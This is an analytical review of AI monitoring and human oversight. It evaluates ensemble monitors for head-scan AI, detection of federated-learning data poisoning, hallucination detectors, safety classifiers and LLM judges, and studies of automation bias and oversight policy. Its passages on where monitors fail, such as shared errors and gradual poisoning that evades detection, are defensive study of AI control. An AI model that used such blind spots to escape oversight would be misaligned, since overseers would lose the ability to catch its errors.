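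They trained the five networks on 18,370 public scans from a 2019 competition and tested the monitor on 2,919 scans from their own institution, Stanford, of which 1,315 showed a bleed. They monitored two products, a commercial one cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration and an open-source model that had come second in the competition. The baseline was each product without the monitor. For the open-source model, they kept its training scans separate from the monitor's. They could not do this for the commercial product, whose vendor may have used the same public scans. Results for the two were similar, and those for the commercial product were:

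| | Product right | Product wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five networks agree with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagrees | 848 | 454 |

The product was wrong on 8.5% of the scans where all five networks agreed with it and on 35% of the others. If a hospital treated any disagreement as an alert, the monitor would catch 77% of the product's errors and raise false alarms on 36% of the scans it read correctly. The networks tended to disagree on scans with very small bleeds, or with calcifications and tumours that look like blood.

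In this dataset, 45% of scans have a bleed, a higher share than in most hospital departments. At Stanford, the share averaged 16.7% over 8,935 scans in late 2024. Fang and colleagues therefore resampled the data to imitate shares of 30%, 15% and 5%, and calculated how much more accurate the product's answers would become if radiologists corrected every error in the decreased-confidence group. The accuracy of "bleed" answers rose by 4.7%, 11% and 38% respectively, relative to the baseline, with false-alarm rates of 0.89%, 0.45% and 0.14%. The accuracy of "no bleed" answers rose by 3.4%, 1.4% and 0.41%, with false-alarm rates of 1.1%, 1.3% and 1.4%.

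Fang and colleagues conclude that the gains outweigh the false alarms for "bleed" answers at every share, but for "no bleed" answers only at 30%. This comparison is misleading because the percentages have different bases. The gain is relative to the accuracy of one kind of answer, while the false-alarm rate appears to be a share of all scans. It is easier to compare counts, which can be worked out from the published figures:

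| Per 1,000 scans | 30% have a bleed | 15% have a bleed | 5% have a bleed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeds the product misses | 121 | 61 | 20 |
| Missed bleeds with decreased confidence | 23 | 11 | 4 |
| Missed bleeds with increased confidence | 27 | 13 | 4 |
| Correct "no bleed" answers with decreased confidence | 11 | 13 | 14 |
| False "bleed" answers | 26 | 32 | 36 |
| False "bleed" answers with decreased confidence | 8 | 10 | 11 |
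| Correct "bleed" answers with decreased confidence | 9 | 5 | 1 |

The monitor is most useful for identifying false "bleed" answers where bleeds are rare. When 5% of cases are bleeds, 11 of the 12 "bleed" answers in which it lowers confidence are wrong. It helps much less with missed bleeds, which are more dangerous. The product misses 40% of all bleeds, and the monitor lowers confidence in only about a fifth of those misses and raises it in slightly more than a fifth.

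The figures could be worse at a new hospital. Fang and colleagues don't describe a separate set of scans for choosing the thresholds, so they probably chose them on the test scans. A hospital would also need to adapt the monitor to its own patients. When 5% of scans had a bleed, small networks trained on 918 scans did better than large ones trained on all 18,370. Fang and colleagues think the large networks had adapted too closely to the training data, where 41% of scans had a bleed.

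### When all the models err together

In 138 cases, the product was wrong and all five networks agreed with it. The product had missed a bleed in 117 of these cases and reported one that was not there in the other 21. In every case, the monitor's guidance to the radiologist would have been to be more confident. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that this could give clinicians false confidence and increase the risk of misdiagnosis.

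These shared errors are far more common than they would be if the networks failed independently. If each network independently missed 40% of bleeds, the same rate as the product, all five would miss the same bleed about 1% of the time. In the test, all five missed 22% of the bleeds that the product had missed. The networks have different designs, but tiny bleeds are hard for all of them to detect, and they were trained on the same scans. Wang and colleagues describe this problem, in which a second check misses the same errors as the first.

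Adding networks improved error detection, but the benefit levelled off at four or five. More training data also helped, up to about 10,000 scans. Fang and colleagues suggest training the monitor on artificial scans with difficult bleeds, but they have not yet tested this. They also suggest tracking agreement over weeks or months, since a shift could indicate a new scanner or a change in patients. That is plausible, but drift that affects all six models alike could leave agreement unchanged.

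*Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026), a later Stanford HAI policy brief from the same group, claims the study demonstrates that EMM can reduce radiologists' cognitive burden. The study cannot show this because no radiologist used the monitor in the test. The brief is more careful about what the monitor covers, calling uncertainty only one dimension of oversight and noting that flawed input data or poor image quality can also undermine a model.

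### AntiVenom

AntiVenom, from Ottun's thesis, uses hardware measurements to look for attacks. Some applications keep learning after release. In federated learning, for example, each drone or sensor trains on the data it collects and sends only its updates to a shared model. An attacker who poisons the data on a few devices can damage the model for all of them, and the data never reach a central server where someone could inspect them.

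Ottun observed that a small computer ran hotter and took longer to finish training when part of the training data was poisoned. He attributes this to poisoned data causing larger updates, which need more processing. This explanation is not fully convincing, because a processor does about the same number of calculations for a large update as for a small one. The longer training may explain more of the extra heat.

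AntiVenom works as follows:

1. It records measurements such as processor use while the device trains.
2. An algorithm finds the change points, the moments when the measurements shift to a new level, and the monitor calculates how often they occur.
3. The monitor compares this rate with a threshold, which is the difference between the device's rate when idle and its rate when training on clean data.
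4. A classifier trained on labelled examples decides whether the device is poisoned.

The score for each device is:

device score = |current rate of change points − threshold|

Suppose a device has 2 change points a minute when idle and 10 when training on clean data. The threshold is 8, and the device's normal score while training is |10 − 8| = 2. If poisoning raises the rate to 18, the score becomes |18 − 8| = 10, which is above the threshold. Ottun set the threshold using an hour of idle data and ten rounds of training on clean data, so an operator has to be sure the device starts out clean.

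The test used ten Raspberry Pi computers, which are common in small robots and drones, and 2,527 photographs of litter. Ottun poisoned between 5% and 30% of the data on one, four, seven or all ten devices by blurring images, covering parts of them, hiding information in them or changing their labels. With clean data, the shared model was right 73.6% of the time. Accuracy was 69% to 73% with one poisoned device, but fell to 36.6% when all ten devices had 30% of their labels flipped.

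Using AntiVenom's score alone, two kinds of classifier correctly labeled an average of 76% of cases as poisoned or clean. Adding the shared model's accuracy and error measures raised the average to 80%, and the better classifier reached 87%. In split learning, where the devices and a server each hold part of the model, the score alone gave 80%. The score alone also gave 80% on a second dataset, of Chinese traffic signs, but adding the model's accuracy lowered that result to 68%.

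It is hard to estimate the number of correct and false alerts from these figures because Ottun reports overall accuracy, not sensitivity and false-alarm rate. If 10 devices in a fleet of 1,000 were poisoned, and the monitor classified both poisoned and clean devices correctly 80% of the time, it would flag 8 poisoned devices and 198 clean ones. The classifier was also trained and tested on the same four attacks. An attacker who used another method or poisoned the data very gradually might be harder to detect.

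Background load is another weakness. Ottun ran 4, 8 and 12 other processes on the devices during training. Poisoned and clean devices still differed by more than chance would explain, but the pattern was inconsistent for some attacks, including label flipping. He does not report the classifier's accuracy under these loads. He recommends AntiVenom for quiet periods and for devices with a single job, and warns that routine tasks scheduled by the operating system can look like an attack. The tests took place at about 23°C, so they don't show how well temperature readings would work on a drone in the sun.

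AntiVenom needs no access to the model, and it uses measurements that the device already collects, unlike the SHAP signal in SPATIAL's attack tests. However, it works only while a device is training, so it could not detect an attack on the inputs of a model that has stopped learning, as most deployed models have.

### Uncertainty across repeated answers

With language models, the main failures that researchers test for are hallucinations and harmful content. One way to detect a hallucination is to ask the model the same question several times, on the theory that it will vary more when it is making something up. Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced the best-known version, semantic entropy, in 2023. The monitor collects several answers, and a second model groups those that have the same meaning. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, puts two answers in the same group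 if each one implies the other. The monitor then calculates:

semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln p, summed over all groups

Here p is each group's share of the answers, although some versions also weight answers by their probability under the model. Suppose a model answers the same question ten times, giving the year a company was founded as 2004 seven times, 2005 twice and 2006 once. The entropy is 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if they were all different.

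SelfCheckGPT, a simpler method described in *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026), measures the fraction of the other answers that contradict the model's main answer. If the main answer in this example is 2004, three of the ten contradict it, so the score is 0.3. Both methods miss errors that the model repeats consistently. If all ten answers give the same wrong year, both scores are 0. EMM has a similar problem, since its confidence is highest when all the networks miss the same bleed.

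Researchers usually compare these detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Results for semantic entropy are mixed. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), it was the strongest single method on one general and one biomedical set of factual questions. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), it averaged 0.773 on three question sets with a Llama model, slightly below the 0.784 for perplexity, which is computed from a single answer. Answer length alone did about as well as some of the more sophisticated detectors.

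The model must generate roughly ten times as much text to produce ten additional answers, and grouping them by meaning can take up to 90 comparisons (45 pairs, each checked in both directions). An application could limit this extra computation to a few important questions, but it would need some other way to choose them.

Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, tested what happens when the data change. They compared 46 uncertainty scores on four tasks:

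- answering short factual questions
- writing long factual texts
- refusing questions about things that don't exist
- staying faithful to a supplied document

The best detector for one task was often mediocre on another. For the same model, the rankings of detectors on different tasks agreed only weakly, with a Kendall's τ of 0.09 to 0.13. At a τ of 0.1, a detector that beats another on one task has about a 55% chance of beating it on another task. Rankings agreed more across models on the same task, with a τ of about 0.7 on the two factual tasks and about 0.3 on the others.

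The scores were weakest at detecting statements that a supplied document didn't support. With Llama-2-13B, the length of the answer alone gave an AUROC of 0.75, while the best of the 46 scores reached 0.69. Length was predictive because the share of answers with at least one hallucination rose from 27% among the shortest fifth to 85% among the longest. Among answers of similar length, it was almost useless.

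Detectors that measure how unusual an answer is compared with reference data did especially badly. Two of them were among the five worst in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model. Agnimo and colleagues suggest that hallucinations need not look unusual, because the same model produces both them and the correct answers. This is another case where a measure of drift would not detect failure.

Scores that needed less compute often did nearly as well as those that needed more. The probability the model assigned to its answer, which requires generating only that answer, ranked responses in much the same order as a method that also compared several answers. But a company that sees only the model's text can't use this score. The study's main limitation is that all three models were small and old, so the exact figures may not apply to current models. Agnimo and colleagues chose them because people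 had already marked the hallucinations in their answers.

### Checking answers against sources

If an application bases its answers on documents, a monitor can compare each answer with them. It splits the answer into claims and uses a second model to check whether the documents support each one. For example, an output filter for draft radiology reports could check each draft against the radiologist's dictated findings.

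AlignScore (2023) is a model trained to estimate whether one text supports another. Agnimo and colleagues used it for comparison because, unlike the uncertainty scores, it has access to reference information. Source checks seem the more natural choice for checking whether answers are faithful to a document, since the uncertainty scores performed weakly on that task. But they test whether the document supports an answer, not whether the answer is true, so they will pass an answer that repeats an error in the document and flag a correct statement that isn't in it. They also don't work for questions that the model answers from memory, unless the monitor first finds a reliable source.

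### Classifiers for harmful content

Companies also use classifiers to detect harmful requests and answers, such as instructions for violence. Tests often report F1, which combines sensitivity and precision and is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

Some classifiers return only a label, while others write out their reasoning first. Writing out the reasoning makes the check slower but doesn't always make it more accurate. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) compares GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning, with CoLaGuard, which carries out similar steps in its internal values. GuardReasoner had an F1 of 84.4% on requests and 83.1% on answers, and CoLaGuard had 84.2% and 83.3%. CoLaGuard took 342 milliseconds per check, compared with about 4.4 seconds for GuardReasoner.

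*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that label-only classifiers came within about one point of a reasoning classifier on harmful text requests. The gap was larger on one set of harmful images, where the reasoning classifier scored 70.9% and the label-only one 65.5%. A company that checks only text may therefore gain little from a reasoning classifier, which is slower.

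Smaller classifiers can be faster still. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents one that remained competitive with much larger classifiers on nine benchmarks. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) tested a probe, a small program that looks for signs of harmful intent in the internal values of a language model. If the probe uses values that the model is already computing for its answer, it adds only 4 milliseconds. The researchers used different hardware, so these times are only a rough guide:

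| Monitor | Time per check |
|---|---|
| Probe that uses the running model's values | 4 ms |
| The same probe run separately | 26 ms |
| GLiGuard | 26 to 73 ms |
| Classifiers with 7 to 9 billion parameters | 50 to 90 ms |
| CoLaGuard | 342 ms |
| GuardReasoner | 4,408 ms |

A high benchmark score can depend on which harmless requests the test includes. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, the classifier ShieldGemma caught 80% to 95% of harmful requests when the harmless ones were ordinary instructions, with the threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 1%. When the harmless requests were chosen to look harmful, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, ShieldGemma caught only 15% to 31% of harmful requests at the same false-alarm rate. Another classifier, WildGuard, caught at least 97.5% in every comparison. But if one request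 in 1,000 were harmful, only about 9% of WildGuard's alerts at this threshold would be for harmful requests.

Monitors' accuracy also depends on language and culture. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) tested classifiers on content from Southeast Asia. When both the request and the answer were harmful, the best classifier labelled both as safe in 25% of cases and only the answer as safe in another 16%. An output filter based on this classifier would have let through 41% of these harmful answers. The classifier was also more likely to label an answer harmful if the request was harmful, even when the answer was a refusal or otherwise safe. An operator who looked only at its alerts would overestimate how often the model complies with harmful requests.

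### A second model as judge

A second language model can serve as a more flexible monitor by reading each answer and judging whether it is correct or acceptable. Developers can describe what to look for in ordinary language instead of training a new classifier. The compute required depends on the judge's size and how much it has to read. Agnimo and colleagues used a judge with 70 billion parameters, more than five times as many as the largest model it judged.

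A judge model labelled the answers in three of the four tasks, and a judge from another developer then repeated the labelling. The two judges agreed closely on short answers and refusals. On long texts, the second judge found fewer hallucinations, but the ranking of the uncertainty scores stayed the same. A judge may therefore be more reliable for comparing two versions of a model than for measuring an error rate. If an operator replaced its judge, the dashboard could show fewer hallucinations even though the monitored model was unchanged.

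Asking the model to judge its own answers takes less compute but worked less well. On the document task, two versions of this method reached AUROCs of 0.63 and 0.67 with Llama-2-13B but were uninformative with the other two models. The reasoning a model writes before its answer has also become a less reliable signal, according to OpenAI's September 2026 account of GPT-6 Astra.

Judges also affect how meaningful the other benchmark results are. *The Illusion of Progress* used a language model to decide which answers were wrong because its decisions matched human judgements better. Using a model as the judge makes large tests practical, but a hallucination detector then gets credit for agreeing with the judge even when the judge is wrong.

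### Known failures, fixed data and no operator

All these tests use failures that someone already knew how to recognise. Ottun planted the poisoned data, radiologists could find the bleeds in the Stanford scans, and people had identified the harmful requests in the benchmarks before any classifier processed them. We can therefore infer little from the detection rates about how well the monitors would detect a new kind of failure.

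The tests also used fixed data. When Fang and colleagues simulated other hospital departments, they changed the share of scans with a bleed but kept the same patients and scanners. The results for ShieldGemma and the 46 uncertainty scores show how much performance can change with a different dataset, and a deployed system's data may change without warning.

Nobody in these tests had to act on the monitor's signal either. Fang and colleagues assumed that radiologists would correct every error in the decreased-confidence group. If 15% of scans show a bleed, radiologists would correct about 21 errors per 1,000 scans, or about 15 if they recognised only 70% of them. Fang and colleagues also assumed that increased confidence does no harm. But in the same 1,000 scans, the monitor would raise confidence in 13 "no bleed" answers for patients who have a bleed. If radiologists would have found some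 of these bleeds without the monitor but miss them because they now look less carefully, this could cancel out much of the monitor's benefit.

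## Experiments with people who oversee AI

A monitor's signal prevents harm only if an operator notices it and reacts correctly. Experiments with people measure how often this happens and what makes it more likely.

### Oversight as signal detection

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses oversight with signal detection theory, which describes how people distinguish a signal from noise. Gaube and colleagues take the same approach and set out the conditions that must be met before a person detects a problem.

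The cue has to be available. If the head-scan tool misses a bleed, the cue could be the bleed itself, faintly visible on the images, or a low confidence score. The cue is of little use if the software hides it, shows it late or scatters it over several systems. For a person on the loop, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that the cue must distinguish a bad action from an unusual one, which a drift index cannot do. The person then has to notice the cue, which is harder on a crowded screen, and interpret it correctly. A radiologist might see the low confidence score but wrongly assume that the patient moved, and a clearer screen would not prevent that mistake.

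Two numbers describe how well a person detects errors. In signal detection theory, sensitivity is the person's ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, written d′. (For a monitor, the same word meant the share of wrong outputs it flags.) Response bias, written c, is the person's general reluctance to reject outputs:

d′ = z(share of wrong outputs rejected) − z(share of right outputs rejected)

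c = −½ × [z(share of wrong outputs rejected) + z(share of right outputs rejected)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Someone who guesses has a d′ of 0. Suppose three radiologists each check 1,000 yes-or-no answers from the head-scan tool, 100 of which are wrong:

| Radiologist | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | c | Wrong answers after review |
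|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 2.17 | 0.56 | 75 |
| B | 90 of 100 | 169 of 900 | 2.17 | −0.20 | 179 |
| C | 48 of 100 | 130 of 900 | 1.01 | 0.56 | 182 |

A and B are equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, but B is more suspicious. C has the same bias as A but less ability. If the hospital told A to be more careful, A might become more like B, catching 20 more errors and rejecting 124 more right answers. To raise d′, the hospital would have to offer better cues, training or more time. An experiment that reported only the share of errors caught would rank B first and would not show that A has the same ability.

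### When review makes a good tool worse

The last column of the table counts all wrong answers, including right yes-or-no answers that became wrong when rejected. The tool alone gives 100 wrong answers. A reduces the number to 75, while B and C almost double it.

If the vendor improves the tool until only 10 answers in 1,000 are wrong, and A keeps working the same way, A corrects 7 errors but spoils about 50 right answers, leaving about 53 wrong. With these rejection rates, A's review reduces the number of wrong answers only if the tool is wrong more than 6.7% of the time.

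Experiments have repeatedly found that when an AI system is more accurate than people, people who use it typically do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article for general readers, describes this pattern, drawing on a 2024 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone and a 2025 paper by Rieger and colleagues. Its examples come from medical diagnosis, baggage screening, face matching, sports betting and fake review detection. In an experiment with physicians in China, experienced radiologists correctly diagnosed a form of lung cancer on CT scans in about 60% of cases and the AI in 80%. Radiologists who worked with the AI were still less accurate than the AI alone.

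The article suggests several reasons. People who are legally and ethically responsible for a decision feel a need to contribute to it. They also underestimate the AI's accuracy, even when they have seen the statistics, and they dismiss advice from a machine that they would accept from a person.

These comparisons are limited as evidence about oversight because they measure average accuracy on the test cases, whereas a hospital also wants a radiologist present in case a new scanner causes the tool to make mistakes. They also tend to count all errors equally. If an uncorrected error were more than about six times as bad as a needless rejection, B would be the best of the three radiologists. The In-Mind article opposes removing people because that would give up any chance of people and AI doing better together. Its suggested remedies include a form of learning to defer.

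### Rare errors and long watches

Reviewers of a good AI system rarely see an error, and this alone changes what they should do. Suppose a reviewer has A's ability and wants as few wrong answers as possible. If the evidence follows two normal curves of equal width, as is usually assumed, the best strategy catches 53% of wrong answers when one answer in 10 is wrong, but only 15% when one in 100 is wrong, because most answers that look suspicious are then right.

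A reviewer who lets most rare errors through may therefore be paying full attention and treating missed errors and needless rejections as equally bad. If a missed error is 20 times as bad as a needless rejection, the best strategy catches 64% of errors when one case in 100 is an error. An organisation that wants its reviewers to do this has to tell them how much worse a missed error is.

Attention also declines over long periods of monitoring. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half-hour, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Gaube and colleagues conclude that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring, and add that productivity targets worsen the problem when they reward quick acceptance of AI outputs.

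Mackworth's finding applies most directly to a person on the loop who watches a live screen for hours. A safety officer who opens a dashboard for ten minutes each morning has less trouble staying alert, but can still get used to seeing nothing wrong. Breaks might help if the decline comes from lower sensitivity, while clearer instructions might be enough if it comes from a growing reluctance to report anything.

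One remedy is to plant known errors among the real outputs, as airports do by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of luggage. Suppose a reviewer checks 120 outputs a day and 1% are wrong. That is about six real errors in a working week, and nobody knows how many the reviewer misses. Planting two errors a day would raise the share of errors to about 2.6% and, within a few months, would show a supervisor how many errors the reviewer catches.

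### Automation bias

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) divides automation bias into omission errors and commission errors. A radiologist makes an omission error by overlooking a bleed because an AI tool did not flag it, and a commission error by reporting a bleed because the tool flagged one, although the images suggest otherwise.

Experts make these errors too. In-Mind describes a flight simulation from 2001 in which faulty advice about ice on the aircraft led experienced pilots to make dangerous decisions. In a 2004 experiment on mammograms, wrong output from a computer aid caused the people reading the scans to miss cancers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 finding that dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

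These results seem to contradict the finding that people override good advice too often, but the same person can do both. Suppose an AI gives 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are right. A reviewer who cannot tell which are wrong, but knows the AI's overall accuracy, follows 80% of them:

| | Recommendation right | Recommendation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer follows it | 64 | 16 |
| Reviewer overrides it | 16 | 4 |

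The final decisions are right in 68 cases, down from 80 for the AI alone. This reviewer accepts 16 of the 20 wrong recommendations, which looks like automation bias, and rejects 16 right ones, which looks like excessive distrust. The underlying problem is that the reviewer can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones (d′ = 0). Training the reviewer to trust the AI less would cause more needless overrides and leave d′ unchanged.

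How often people override recommendations is therefore a poor measure of oversight. Yet Green describes guidance from European and British data protection authorities under which decisions may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. The reviewer in the table overrides one recommendation in five and might well pass such a test.

### Explanations and confidence displays

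Green reviews several experiments in which explanations meant to help people interpret a model's output did not help them use its predictions, and sometimes made them trust wrong recommendations more. Lai and Tan (2019) found that trust rose even when the explanations had no basis in how the algorithm worked. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) found that people who could see how a model worked were worse at detecting and correcting its errors. Perhaps the extra information left them less attention for the case itself.

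Gaube and colleagues cite two later experiments that suggest when explanations help. In 2023, physicians without specialist training in reviewing X-rays benefited from explained advice, provided the advice was correct. In 2024, Cecil and colleagues found that explanations did not reduce the harm from incorrect advice in a personnel selection task. An overseer most needs help when the advice is wrong, so explanations may improve ordinary work with an AI system without improving oversight of it. This weakens the case for SHAP and LIME charts on a monitoring dashboard, at least until someone shows that they help operators catch more errors.

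Confidence displays address the problem more directly because they can show people which outputs to doubt. However, the benefits of confidence scores and of training appear inconsistent, according to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024). The In-Mind article reports that people often struggle to use probabilities such as "75%" and suggests low, medium and high categories instead. Radiologists could test this idea with the ensembled monitoring model for head scans, which already sorts its advice into three levels.

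Any display is limited by how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Alerts that are often false

Psychologists who study alarms distinguish compliance (responding when the alarm sounds) from reliance (assuming all is well when it is silent). In most experiments with imperfect alarms, people complied less after noticing false alarms and depended more on their own judgement. The person and the alarm together often detected problems less well than the alarm alone.

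Ignoring some alerts is reasonable when most are false. At an alert precision of 15%, a reviewer who dismisses an alert without reading it is right 85% of the time. In the earlier example with 585 alerts a day, reviewers who read every alert corrected 63 errors. If they dismissed half of the alerts at random, they would correct about 32. The loss would be smaller if they could tell which alerts to skip, for example from the monitor's score shown with each one.

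When a monitor seldom misses an error, people have good reason to rely on it and stop looking when it raises no alert, so they are less likely to catch the errors it does miss. Lowering the alert threshold to catch more errors may therefore lose some of its benefit, because reviewers take the more frequent alerts less seriously and look less carefully at outputs that weren't flagged.

### Discriminatory recommendations

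In the experiments described so far, each output had a right answer that a careful person might find. Discrimination is harder to oversee because it may appear only across many decisions. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested human oversight of discrimination with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), a study from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service.

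The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as applicants. These people added up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for work performance. They also received a small loan that tripled in value and decided how much to pay back. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted each applicant's performance. "Generic" models used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. "Fair" models left out gender and nationality, which lowered their accuracy from about 92% to 85%. (Always predicting the more common result would have been right about 70% of the time.)

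Each professional then made 12 choices, each between two applicants. Of the professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. The AI graded each applicant overall and on every characteristic, using LIME explanations, so users of the generic AI could see that it gave men better grades. The researchers also warned these users that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate. Part of each professional's pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

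The advice only weakly influenced individual choices. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one. They also earned no more with an AI than without one, although most would have earned significantly more by following either AI every time.

But across thousands of choices, even this weak influence changed who was successful. Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. The fair AI removed the bias in favour of women but did not reduce the bias by nationality. The generic AI led to bias against women and discrimination against Italians. A professional who made 12 choices could hardly have noticed any of this, so individual overseers lacked the cue.

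Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences, and describe this as aversion to algorithms. Their analysis supports the narrower claim that the professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices about as strongly with either AI as without one. This is also evidence against the worry that biased people could use a fair AI as a neutral baseline and discriminate more precisely.

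The payment scheme makes the result harder to interpret. The generic AI predicted performance better, so professionals who rejected its advice on fairness grounds risked earning less. Recruiters may face a similar conflict at work. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants generally put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also asked for guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions were right.

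*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the full report on the project, recommends monitoring the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions, letting people justify overrides, and giving decision-makers data on their own biases. A fairness monitor should therefore measure the final decisions as well as the model's recommendations. Measuring only the fair model's recommendations would have missed the preference for Germans that the professionals added. Kaya and Bogers (2026) note that few studies compare the fairness of hiring decisions made by people, by AI and by both together.

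### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Green uses evidence of this kind to argue that governments should stop treating human oversight as protection against faulty algorithms. He surveyed 41 policy documents, including the proposal for the EU's AI Act. Some of the policies restrict decisions made solely by a machine, others require that a person be able to override the algorithm, and the strictest demand "meaningful" oversight.

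Green argues that each approach to human oversight fails. An agency can escape a ban on solely automated decisions by having an employee approve them without checking. Letting people override an algorithm helps only if they can tell when it is wrong, and in most of the research they cannot. In experiments by Green and Yiling Chen in 2019, online crowd workers usually misjudged when to depart from an algorithm's risk predictions, and showed racial bias in how they used them. Outside experiments, police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

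Green found that no policy defines "meaningful" oversight. The term usually means that people have the authority to override the algorithm, understand it, and consider all relevant information. He thinks these conditions either fail to improve decisions or are extremely hard to achieve, because automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to verify the system.

Green also argues that requiring ineffective oversight does harm because it makes a faulty system look acceptable. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider scores from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, as long as they kept their discretion. According to Green, there is no reason to use the score unless it is allowed to change the sentence, and in that case the court has to show that the score is good enough, which a judge's discretion does not do.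 Oversight also shifts blame to front-line staff, who had little say in choosing or designing the system.

Green proposes that an agency justify in writing why an algorithm is appropriate, with evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would have to review and approve this justification before the agency could use the system. Green does not want to ban algorithms altogether or to leave decisions to them.

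Green defines human oversight as a person's judgement at the moment of a particular decision, so his objections to it do not directly apply to a safety team that looks for error patterns once a month. Some of his evidence also does not separate mistakes from disagreement with the algorithm. A judge who detains more people than the algorithm recommends may simply be less willing to accept risk, although this cannot justify treating defendants with equal scores differently because of their race.

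Green mentions a contrary case, in which staff who screened reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors in an algorithm's risk scores. They presumably had information about the families that did not depend on the score, whereas the professionals in the hiring experiment had almost exactly the same information as the AI.

### The conditions for effective oversight

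Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence is mixed and reply by asking when oversight can work. According to the summary by Langer and colleagues, it depends on four things, each of which some of the research bears on:

| Condition | What it means | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The person can change the output or stop the system | Judges and the hiring professionals had this power, and it was not enough |
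| Epistemic access | The person understands the relevant parts of the situation | Pilots and mammogram readers could not reliably tell that the advice was wrong |
| Self-control | The person is in a state to act on their own judgement | Attention declines during long watches |
| Fitting intentions | The person wants to reduce the risks in question | The hiring professionals put their company's interests first |

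On this account, the hiring experiment supports both sides. It confirms Green's claim that the presence of a person does not prevent discrimination. But it also suggests that the professionals failed because they could not see the overall pattern and had a financial motive to ignore it, and an employer could change both. The experiments on explanations are harder to reconcile with Sterz and colleagues' view, because they show that giving someone an explanation, an obvious way to improve their understanding, may not work.

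Sterz and colleagues also argue that a person who meets these conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. An organisation therefore cannot fairly blame an overseer who lacked the power or information to act, which agrees with Green's complaint about scapegoats.

The law may assign responsibility for these conditions to the wrong party. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that Article 14 obliges the provider to make overseers aware of automation bias, although the deployer controls motivation, workload and other causes. For example, a vendor that puts a warning on the screen still cannot give radiologists more time per scan. Awareness may not be enough if Green is right that the bias persists despite training.

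After any failure, someone can also use a list of conditions as an excuse by claiming that one of them was missing, so an organisation has to test its oversight in advance. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the AI Act, argues that nobody should rely on human oversight if tests show that it fails to prevent harm, which is close to Green's demand for evidence. EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, likewise defines effective oversight by its positive effect on outcomes. For testing oversight, Langer, Lazar and Baum, in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and experiments in many different settings, which take a lot of resources.

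### Crowd workers, professionals and trained operators

Many experiments use students or crowd workers because they are cheap and available in large numbers. Such participants can show how people in general respond to a false alarm or a confidence score. They are a weaker guide to how many errors a trained operator would catch, because they lack the knowledge that might reveal an error and face no consequences for missing one. Experts would not necessarily do better, though, as the studies of pilots and radiologists show.

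Recruiting professionals solves only part of the problem. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, 44% of participants had more than five years' experience and 55% often used decision support systems. But the task gave them little chance to use their professional skills, because they had to choose between anonymous strangers on the basis of six characteristics. In the interviews, they said their strength was judging an applicant's particular situation.

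A single session also can't show how operators change over time. They may learn a monitor's weaknesses, stop reading its alerts, or lose skills they no longer practise. Gaube and colleagues cite a 2025 observational study of endoscopists as evidence that working with AI can erode the expertise needed to oversee it.

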